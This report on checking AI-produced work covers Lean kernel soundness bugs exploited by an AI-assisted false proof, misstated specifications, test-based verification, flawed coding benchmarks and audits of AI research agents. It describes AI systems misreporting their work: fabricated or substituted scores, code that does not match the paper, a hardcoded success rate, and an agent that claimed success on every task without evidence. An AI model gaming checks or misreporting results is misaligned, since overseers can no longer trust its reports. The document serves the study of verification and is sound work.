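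The theorem in OpenAI's Lean file gives a slightly slower running time than the paper, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. The ratio still shrinks to zero, so this theorem also refutes the hypothesis. Szeider read the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover many of the results that relied on the hypothesis from a weaker replacement, which rules out only algorithms that solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for some constant ε above zero.

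Anthropic published its own refutation on the same day, also with a Lean proof. The proof's documentation warns that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". Other copies of the models that wrote the proof had compared the file with the paper. Both companies' Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical model of a computer, whereas their papers gave running times for a model of an ordinary one. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, pointed out on the day of the announcements that the step between the two models was informal, and on 6 November he reported further checks that closed this gap for both. The kernel could not have revealed the gap, because each formal theorem was correct as written.

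### The Collatz episode

The Collatz rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Applied repeatedly, starting from 6, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with the help of AI. Lean accepted it, and it contained no "sorry", the placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold. A kernel that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept any theorem, because anything follows from a contradiction. Gopinathan reported the problem, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. They released it as version 4.32.2 the same day, after Joachim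 Breitner, a Lean developer, reviewed it and suggested improvements. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from the postmortem De Moura published on 1 August.

The bug was in how the kernel handled data types nested inside other data types. It translated each such definition into a simpler form before checking it. The translation could drop part of the original, and the kernel would then miss any malformed expression in that part. Lean's front end would have caught the expression, but a program running inside Lean can send a definition straight to the kernel. De Moura's postmortem describes the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's underlying logic.

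Six days earlier, version 4.32.1 had fixed an unrelated kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, an attacker could exploit the bug only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel, where there were already cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. For proofs that might be dishonest, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator. The bug did not affect comparator because it exports the finished proof and checks it in a separate process that the hostile program cannot reach.

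In the Collatz bug, the malformed expression was part of the proof itself, so it survived the export and reached a kernel that lacked the same check. According to Lean's notes on version 4.32.2, an attacker could exploit the bug even through comparator.

Comparator's users could also run nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but it had a bug of its own, which Jeremy Chen had reported. Because of that bug, a week-old version of nanoda accepted the malformed expression in Kumar's file. Nanoda's fix came a week before Gopinathan's report, so the latest version on the day Kumar published the file would have rejected it.

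| Checker | Could the Collatz bug get a false proof through? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel before 4.32.2 | Yes | It skipped part of the definition |
| comparator with that kernel alone | Yes | The malformed part survived the export |
| lean4lean, another Lean checker | Yes | Its code for these definitions is a port of the official kernel's |
| nanoda, a week old | Only in combination with nanoda's own bug | It checked that part, but not thoroughly enough |
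| nanoda, up to date | No | It no longer had its own bug |

### Are several kernels harder to fool than one?

The argument for using several kernels is that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Suppose each of two kernels accepts one flawed proof in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, only one flawed proof in a million will get past both.

That calculation works for accidental errors, but a prover that searches for bugs can tailor its proof to the kernels. It needs only one bug in each kernel, not a bug they share, so the total effort of finding them is a sum, not a product. The prover must then exploit both bugs in a single proof, as the Collatz file did. Kumar believes the two bugs overlapped in time by coincidence, but de Moura's postmortem notes that he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both bugs were found then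 because models had become strong enough to find them.

Kernels also lose their independence when one borrows from another, as lean4lean did. De Moura still concludes that checking with an independent kernel works if users keep both kernels up to date, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs. The episode supports both points. Nanoda's separate design would have exposed the false proof, but someone who had not updated for a week had two kernels that accepted it.

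People had found few serious bugs in Lean's kernel before 2026, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). AI has made such bugs easier to find, for defenders as well as attackers. Lean 4.34.0, released in September, fixed three soundness bugs in the kernel that AI testing had uncovered, according to its release notes (Lean, 2026). Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points to soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, but an accepted proof does not show whether the model that wrote it would try.

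Lean's developers encourage people to write more kernels, and the public Lean Kernel Arena holds 36 checkers. Breitner has also built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge published in November 2026. Some other program has to check the proof about con-leche, so some trust is still needed. But that proof is fixed and people can examine it for years, whereas an unverified kernel has to withstand every new proof an AI can devise.

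### Fermat's Last Theorem from a false assumption

Even a kernel with no bugs checks only that a theorem follows from its axioms, the statements assumed without proof. Most mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms, and a Lean command lists the axioms that a given theorem uses.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why an auditor should read that list. It presents a few lines of code that Lean 4.33.1 marked as a proof of the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but the code did not validly prove it. The code relied on a mismatch between two versions of a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. Lean has a logical definition of the function for use in proofs and a compiled version that runs much faster. For a piece at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gave an empty string, but the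 compiled version returned the whole string.

The mismatch entered the proof through native_decide, a command that settles a calculation by running compiled code. Lean records the result as an extra axiom because the kernel has not checked the calculation. Trail of Bits showed by one method that the piece was empty and by the other that it was not, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction. The error was in the compiled string function. The kernel had correctly checked a deduction from a false axiom, and the list of axioms included the extra one. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

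### Proving the wrong statement

A proof can be valid and use only standard axioms but still prove something other than what its readers think. The Xena Project gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, a^n + b^n does not equal c^n. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would soon be noticed, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone typed the condition as "n ≥ 3 and n < 3", no number would satisfy it, and the kernel would accept a trivial proof.

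Extra kernels do not catch such mistakes. *The Footprint Moved* describes how the website Artificial Wasteland audited the 26 Lean files behind its own claims. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. Xena Project found a similar gap on a larger scale in OpenAI's October papers. It counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

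A person who knows Lean can usually compare a short statement with its English version. Other statements are long because Lean's standard library lacks the concepts they need. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. An error in defining one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. However, a successful proof does not help rule out errors that make a theorem easier to prove.

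The written argument can also differ from the formal one even when both reach the same conclusion. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof showing that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds that intermediate results in the Lean code often need stronger conditions than their counterparts in the paper. The Lean proof establishes its final theorem but does not show that every step in the paper is correct. *Unit* (2026) suggests making the comparison easier by giving each concept and step in the text a matching, named piece of code.

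People still have to judge whether the formal definitions match their intended meaning. Language models developed both the argument and the Lean proof for *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026), and the paper states that this correspondence "requires human inspection".

### How often AI writes the right specification

When Lean checks a program, the statement to prove is the program's specification. Slides from Lean (2026) describe an AI that rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. This guarantee is useful, but a program that stored every file unchanged could satisfy the same theorem.

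In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI handles this part of the work. They took 500 real software problems, each with a known correct fix, and used AI to write a formal specification for each. In one problem, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it had calculated the wrong limits for the axes. The specification requires the limits to form a box that contains every point of the plot. It also requires each side of the box to touch at least one point, because the first requirement alone would allow a box a thousand times too large.

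To find gaps of this kind, Ma and colleagues had language models look for correct behaviour that each specification would forbid, and try to write a faulty program that satisfied it. If either attempt succeeded, the specification went back for revision. The specification also had to reject the original buggy code and most of the altered versions of the correct program, each made by one small change.

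These specifications could be compared against a known answer. Ma and colleagues then asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to write specifications from only the problem report and the existing code. Three AI auditors judged each specification, which passed if a majority accepted it on all five of the study's criteria. On average, 56% passed across Lean and two other verification systems, and 61.4% passed with Lean alone. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was a lack of faithfulness. The specification left out some of the behaviour the problem report required, so a program could satisfy it and still fail to solve the problem.

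The main obstacle was writing a correct specification, rather than proving that the code met it. When the model wrote its own specification and verified its code against it, it solved roughly 85% of the problems, as judged by the original software tests, which was about the same as without any verification. With a correct specification, it solved about 95%. The auditors rejected 50.5% of the model's own specifications for problems it solved and 92.3% for problems it did not.

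Because the auditors are language models, Ma and colleagues treat their verdicts as evidence, not proof. A proof checker is sound only for checking that the program meets its specification. Deciding whether the specification captures what someone wanted takes judgement, so a verifier of that step can accept a wrong specification.

### Proof-carrying output

In some fields outside mathematics, an authority has already written down the rules. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose what they call proof-carrying output for AI systems working under such rules. A named authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can evaluate for any input x and output y. The AI system must return each answer with a machine-checkable proof that φ(x, y) holds, and the user runs an independent checker on the proof before acting on the answer.

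The idea extends proof-carrying code, an older approach in which a program comes with a proof about its behaviour. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations. They used Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and a logic for statements about signals that change over time. Such a logic can express requirements like "whenever the distance to the car ahead falls below 20 metres, the speed drops within two seconds".

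The proposal also leaves a record for later disputes. Before acting, the user records a commitment to the question, the specification, the answer, the proof, the version of the checker and the time in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The commitment hides its contents, so the user can keep the proof private until an audit. An auditor can then establish what the user had checked before making the decision, and under which version of the rules.

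Avni and colleagues limit the method to rules that a computer can always evaluate, which excludes free-form prose. They also set aside whether the specification is right and whether the inputs are genuine. In the tax example, a proof can show that the amount due follows from the declared income under the published rules, but it would still pass if the taxpayer had declared only half of their income.

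## Testing code written by stronger models

Few programs are formally proven to work on every input. Programmers usually rely on unit tests instead. Each test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with the right answer, so nobody has to read the code. The tests provide no direct evidence about other inputs.

HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, includes one that asks for the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an early code-writing model, produced this answer:

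```
def get_positive(l: list):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The program's `int` cuts off everything after the decimal point, so 2.5 becomes 2. The program passes the exercise's own tests, which use only whole numbers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) report in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that it fails a larger set of tests that includes decimals.

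### Retrying until the tests pass

A model can keep writing programs until one passes the tests. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 5% of incorrect ones. If one in five of the model's programs is correct, a program that passes is correct 83% of the time. If only one in a hundred is correct, that falls to 17%.

More attempts raise the chance that a program passes the tests, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. The weaker model needs about 17 attempts on average, instead of 4, to produce a program that passes, and that program is still wrong five times out of six.

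The calculation assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of being correct, that every incorrect program has the same 5% chance of passing, and that the model learns nothing from its failures. In practice, a model that is shown which test failed may fix the bug, or may write code that handles only that input. The false acceptance rate also varies between tasks, and can be close to 100% where the tests miss the model's usual mistake.

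### The 2024 experiments

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan set out this limit in full in a 2024 paper first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They used the standard tests of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple exercises, as the verifier, and much larger test sets for the same exercises to check whether a program was really correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

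Accepted programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Even with unlimited retries, several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the experiments. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

Stroebl and colleagues then scored each accepted program, adding one point if it was correct and subtracting points if it was wrong. When a wrong program lost four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. When the penalty for a wrong program was high enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

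Retrying does more harm across a mixture of tasks than the simple calculation suggests. Their mathematical model divides tasks into easy and hard. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks were easy, with an 87% chance of success on each attempt, and 42% were hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accepted every correct program and 25% of incorrect ones. With these values, the chances for a randomly chosen task are:

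| Attempt | Tests accept a correct program | Tests accept an incorrect program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

The model solves most easy tasks on the first attempt, so the tasks left for later attempts are mostly hard. From the third attempt on, more wrong programs than right ones pass the tests. Of the programs that pass on the first attempt, 84% are correct. If the model keeps trying until it has a passing program for every task, the share of passing programs that are correct falls to 72%.

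Developers also train models on programs that pass tests, and Stroebl and colleagues expected imperfect tests to spoil this training data. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for that in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*. Training a model on successful attempts at automatically generated tasks raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work, from 47.9% to 53.6%. When the researchers left out one of the checks on the tasks, 8% of the tasks were invalid and the score reached only 48.3%. The amount of training text also differed between the two runs, which may explain part of the gap.

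### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of how well AI could write software. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older collection and kept 500. Each problem is a real issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code but not the tests. Its change has to pass tests that failed before the original fix, and tests that check everything else still works.

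OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem. About 82 of the problems (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark, had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

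In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. In one problem, the model had to make a tool called pyreverse read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which was not in the description, so a correct solution failed if it used any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. In one of these, the original programmer had fixed three issues in a function from the mathematics library SymPy, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the model covered only one.

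Some models passed tests that reject most correct solutions, because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not require. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorised the parameter from the project's release notes. Such tests therefore favour models that have memorised the original solution.

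METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. METR does not treat this as a fixed limit on the models' ability, because the models had no chance to revise their code after feedback, as a human programmer could have. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

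### Grading by maintainers' standards

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, asks whether a maintainer would accept the change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria. Some criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero. The grading combines ordinary tests with several other checks:

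- A language model adapts the tests to the names used in the solution, so that a correct program does not fail for calling a function something else.
- The grader runs the model's own tests on the original, broken code, where they must fail. A test that passes there has not captured the problem.
- Limits on files and lines reject changes that stray beyond the task.
- A language model reviews the code against written standards of style and design.

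One task required a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that every warning in a program should use. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The program behaves correctly today, so a test of its output would pass. But if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, only the first line of these warnings would go to the new destination, and the rest would still go to the error output.

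Each task's author also tries to get a deliberately wrong solution accepted, then writes an unusual but correct one to see whether the criteria reject it. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, an alternative that OpenAI had recommended, but in their post they apply that figure once to false acceptances alone and once to both false acceptances and false rejections.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes stricter grading criteria and larger tasks, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code than in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the earlier version, and Gemini 4 Argon dropped from 47.5% to 26.3%. Because the tasks changed along with the grading, these drops don't show how much bad code the earlier version let through.

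This kind of verification takes a lot of labor. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the original 150 tasks, or over 6,000 hours in total. That much work is practical for a benchmark that compares models, but not for checking every change a model writes. Cognition also keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them, which makes it harder for outsiders to measure the grading errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* has the label "Not enough info".

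### Measuring a verifier's errors

An auditor can test a verifier on outputs already known to be right or wrong. Li and colleagues did this for the verifier behind their training tasks. In each task, an AI agent sees examples of a scientific program's inputs and outputs and must write a program that behaves the same way. The verifier runs the new program on hidden inputs and compares the results, allowing for small numerical differences. Hiding the inputs matters because, in 2,781 attempts by Qwen3.8-Max, 1,591 programs ran but gave identical outputs for different hidden inputs.

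They first tuned the verifier on outputs they had altered in known ways, until it rejected all 28,808 invalid ones. By the 3/n rule, this result would put the false acceptance rate below about 0.01%. They then froze the verifier and tested it on 1,200 new cases, including kinds of error that were not in the tuning cases. It wrongly accepted 3 of 800 invalid outputs (0.38%) and wrongly rejected 6 of 400 valid ones (1.5%). The false acceptance rate on the new cases was 36 times the bound from the tuning cases, because a verifier tuned to catch one set of errors will do better on that set than on others.

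Two of the false acceptances were circuit designs with a value off by one unit, which was within the permitted tolerance. The third was a slightly slanted 3D shape. All six false rejections were 3D surfaces that matched the reference but were divided into different triangles. The audit contained only 24 valid 3D shapes, so the verifier rejected a quarter of them, compared with an overall rate of 1.5%.

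Two people then judged 200 of the cases without seeing the labels or the verifier's decisions. By their final judgement, the verifier had accepted 2 of 100 invalid outputs and rejected 2 of 100 valid ones. With so few cases, the true rates could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The difference between 0.38% and 2% matters a great deal for a model that is right once in a hundred attempts, because 73% of its accepted outputs would be correct with the error rates from the larger audit, but only 33% with those from the human review.

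Li and colleagues made their invalid outputs by altering valid ones, and a model's own mistakes may look different. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) audited verifiers' decisions on real model outputs. The models had to find counterexamples to false mathematical claims, and short Python programs written by another AI model checked their answers. One of the researchers reviewed 177 decisions and found that 2 of 101 acceptances and 2 of 76 rejections were wrong. Their "false-accept rate" of 2% is the share of accepted outputs that were wrong, not the share of wrong outputs that were accepted. It depends on how often the models were right, so it would be higher for a weaker model.

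### Combining many fallible verifiers

If no single verifier is reliable enough, an auditor can combine several. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) presents Weaver, a system that does this with 33 verifiers. Some are language models that judge answers, and others are reward models, which are trained to score answers. Weaver has been tested on mathematics and multiple-choice questions rather than code, but its statistical method applies to any verifiers that give yes-or-no verdicts.

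A simple vote gives a poor verifier as much influence as a good one. Weaver instead gives each verifier a weight based on its accuracy, which it estimates from how often the verifiers agree. In the simplest case, half of all answers are correct, and each verifier is equally accurate on correct and incorrect ones. Two verifiers with accuracies u and v agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

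uv + (1 − u)(1 − v)

Let U = 2u − 1 and V = 2v − 1, so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy. Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives UV.

Suppose the first and second verifiers agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. The three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives U² = 0.64, so U = 0.8 and the first verifier is 90% accurate. The same method gives 80% and 60% for the other two. Nobody had to look up a correct answer. (U = −0.8 also fits, so the method has to assume that most verifiers do better than chance.)

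Weaver can then weigh the votes. If the first verifier accepts an answer and the other two reject it, the odds that it is correct are 9 × ¼ × ⅔, or 1.5 to 1, so the answer is probably right even though a majority vote would reject it.

The full system is not limited by the constraints of this example. It turns every score into a yes or no, discards verifiers that give nearly the same verdict on everything, and fits the accuracies to all the agreement rates at once. It needs a few questions with known answers to estimate how often the responses are correct and to set the thresholds. In one comparison, average accuracy was 84.5% when 1% of the questions had known answers and 87.5% when 5% did.

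For the main results, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 responses to each question and each method chose one. GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions.

| Method | GPQA Diamond | Average of four question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first response | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Take the most common answer | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Average ten reward models equally | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
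| Choose perfectly | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver's average was one point above that of o3-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI. *Weaver* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen) reports that the individual verifiers were far less accurate, at between 43% and 62% on GPQA Diamond. When 20 or more verifiers agreed, their joint choice was right 91% of the time, compared with 48% when they were evenly split.

The full system needs about 3,300 verdicts per question, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model with 400 million weights to imitate the combined score. The small model kept 98.7% of the full system's accuracy and reduced the compute needed for checking by up to 99.97%.

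Weaver always chooses one of the responses, so it will return a wrong answer if all 100 are wrong. It had trouble with a set of very hard competition problems, where few of the responses were correct.

### When verifiers make the same mistakes

The calculation above assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent. Suppose the second and third verifiers are each 60% accurate and make the same mistakes, while the first is still 90% accurate. The second and third agree every time, and each agrees with the first on 58% of answers. The method therefore gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the second and third verifiers and 58% for the first.

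Real verifiers overlap only partly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding verifiers raised accuracy by up to 8.5% over the best single one, but that each addition helped less than the one before. They attribute the shrinking gains to biases that the verifiers share on hard questions.

As with the Lean checkers that shared code, extra verifiers add little if they all make the same mistake. If 1% of incorrect programs contain only a kind of bug that every verifier misses, those programs will pass however many similar verifiers the auditor adds. If the model writes a correct program once in a hundred attempts, about half of the accepted programs would be wrong, even if the verifiers caught every other bug.

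The risk is greatest when one model writes both the program and its tests. If the model has misunderstood the task, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding, and they will then accept the wrong program and reject a correct one. Stroebl and colleagues used only tests written by people, and left open how their results would change with tests written by a model.

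## Rerunning the experiments that AI researchers report

Some AI systems now carry out whole research projects. They choose a question, write the code, run the experiments and write the paper. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) describes one system that produces papers for about $15 each and another, FARS, that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours.

A well-written paper can report an experiment that was never run, or a score that its code does not produce. A verifier who has the code can rerun it and compare the output with the reported results. The verifier doesn't need the skill to invent the method, but rerunning the code doesn't show whether the method was a sensible way to answer the question.

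### Evidence that an experiment ran

At minimum, a verifier can require a record that the experiment took place. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Ruiying Chen (2025) gave an agent eight tasks, such as loading a set of images and training a model on them. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. With only prompts telling it to reflect on its work, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks but left no evidence for any of them.

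EviBound adds two checkpoints. Before the run, the plan must list the files and measurements that would prove success, and three agents must approve the list. After the run, a program looks up the run in an experiment log and checks that it finished and that the files exist. With both checkpoints, seven of eight tasks passed, and the first checkpoint blocked the other task because its list was malformed. With only the second checkpoint, two of the eight tasks failed.

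The test was small, and Chen designed all the tasks. The agent without checkpoints was not required to log its runs, so a missing record does not prove that it skipped the work. The program can check that a measurement falls within an expected range, but it does not otherwise check the files' contents. An experiment with a serious bug can finish normally and save every file on the list.

### The four checks in ScientistOne's audit

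In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe a research system they built at Google and their audit of it and four others. Each system wrote 15 papers, three on each of five computing problems, such as reducing the cost of sending data through cloud networks. All five systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each problem came with an evaluator, a program that scores solutions.

The audit makes four checks:

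1. A model finds the main score in the paper. A program then runs the submitted solution on the official evaluator five times. The paper passes if its score is within 1% of the average, or within three standard deviations if that range is wider.
2. Models read the code for breaches of the task's rules, such as stored answers to known test cases. The majority of five verdicts decides.
3. A program looks up every reference in academic databases, and a model compares the reference with the records it finds.
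4. Models compare the method in the paper with the code, again by majority vote. The paper may leave out details, but it may not describe a different algorithm.

Only the reruns and the database searches are mechanical. People reviewed every failure that the first three checks flagged and a sample of the fourth check's verdicts.

| System | Scores that reproduced | Papers that broke the rules | References that don't exist | Methods that matched the code |
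|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI-Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The score check leaves out three papers per system because the score for one problem depends on the speed of the hardware.

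One paper from Sakana's system reported a score of 25.39 for code that scored 22.79. The model that wrote the paper had taken the higher number from a side experiment. A paper from AutoResearchClaw reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the system had substituted its own measure. The paper used that measure consistently, so a reader without the evaluator could easily have missed the problem. In another AutoResearchClaw paper, the reported score was within about 3% of the rerun score, but the code contained none of the three techniques the paper described.

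Other failures had innocent causes. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 solutions lacked helper files they needed when the auditors ran them. Most of the rule violations by Sakana's system occurred because its design suited the tasks poorly. Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the other systems on the second and fourth checks.

Papers can have faults even where the table shows zero. In one problem, the task was to rearrange a database table so that a language model could process it with less repeated work. Solutions from three systems raised their scores by moving values out of their proper columns, because the evaluator counted rows and characters but did not check that each value stayed in its column. Most of the five judges flagged AI-Researcher's solution, but only two flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged ScientistOne's, so those two count as clean. Meng and colleagues disclose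 both cases and say that the true failure rates are probably higher than the reported ones. They also note that a reference can exist without supporting the claim that cites it.

### Where the figure of 21.2% comes from

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoop*, cite an audit called FabScore, in which 21.2% of claims in one set of AI-generated papers were fabricated and AI reviewers missed 86.2% of the fabricated claims in a different set of papers.

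*FABSCORE* (Hui Chen, Zhao and colleagues) used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to audit 144 papers. The agent extracted 6,978 claims, mostly numerical results, and compared each with the code and logs, running the code when reading was not enough. It verified 50% of the claims, judged 21.2% fabricated and could not decide on the other 28.8%. Excluding the undecided claims, it judged about 30% fabricated.

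"Fabricated" in this audit means that the paper does not match its code, data or results, whether or not the mismatch was deliberate. Some cases were programming errors, but others are harder to excuse. One paper submitted to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research with AI as the main author, reported a success rate of 85.5%. Its evaluation script started from a fixed value of 0.85 and added random noise, so rerunning it would give roughly the same rate.

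The second figure covers only Agents4Science submissions. In 38 of them, FabScore found 1,027 fabricated claims. The conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about 142 of these and overlooked the other 86.2%. The reviewers relied mainly on the text. Of the 49 reviews that caught a fabrication, about 4% did so by comparing the paper with its code. The developers of FARS avoided automated reviewers for this reason. They recruited human experts and combined their reviews with an audit of the files behind each paper (*FARS*, 2026).

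The share of fabricated claims ranged from 0.4% for FARS, the newest system in the sample, to 53.6% for the papers that Agents4Science rejected. The overall share of 21.2% therefore depends heavily on which papers the researchers included and is a poor estimate for any one system.

Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that Claude Code flagged in a sample of 30 papers, but they did not search for ones it had missed. A second agent, OpenAI's Codex, raised more false alarms on the same papers, but the experts confirmed 270 of the 337 fabrications it flagged. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, Claude Code missed at least 128 of those 270, or nearly half.

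### Fixed rules and a model auditor

VeriLoop, from November 2026, combines a check that needs little compute with one that needs more. The first layer is a set of fixed rules that run in milliseconds without a language model. They search the experiment's logs for each decimal number in the report and catch errors such as a reversed sign. They also scan the code for suspicious patterns, such as typed-in results or invented data that replaces a missing file. In the second layer, a model that cannot change the files reads the code, logs and report and looks for errors in the reasoning.

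Yang and colleagues tested both layers on 16 projects by AI agents. They froze the project files so that every auditor saw the same version. Seven projects were defective, including five in which the researchers had inserted errors.

| Auditor | Defective projects caught | Clean projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5 of 7 | 7 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet | 6 of 7 | 9 of 9 |
| Codex | 7 of 7 | 9 of 9 |
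| Fixed rules and Codex, where either can block | 7 of 7 | 7 of 9 |

The fixed rules missed a bug in a script that split the data into segments. To calculate the average error in a segment, the script divided by the number of points in the whole data set instead of the number in that segment. For a root-mean-square error, this would halve the reported figure in a segment with a quarter of the points. The script ran without an error message, and the wrong numbers in the report matched the logs. Claude Sonnet missed the bug in all six of its readings, while Codex found it every time.

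With so few projects, the 95% interval for Codex's detection rate runs from 65% to 100%. The researchers could also see these projects when they finished writing the fixed rules, and one of the rules' five detections was for the wrong reason. The researchers then tested the unchanged rules on 21 new tasks. The agents completed 18 and made none of the errors the tasks were designed to elicit, so the new tasks measured only false alarms, which occurred in two of the 18 reports.

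In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Zhaohe Dong (2026) tested a similar combination on 74 pairs of reports, one correct and one faulty. In 49 of the faulty reports, the numbers disagreed with other files. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results file and the report. Tracing numbers to their sources caught all of the first 49 but none of the other 25.

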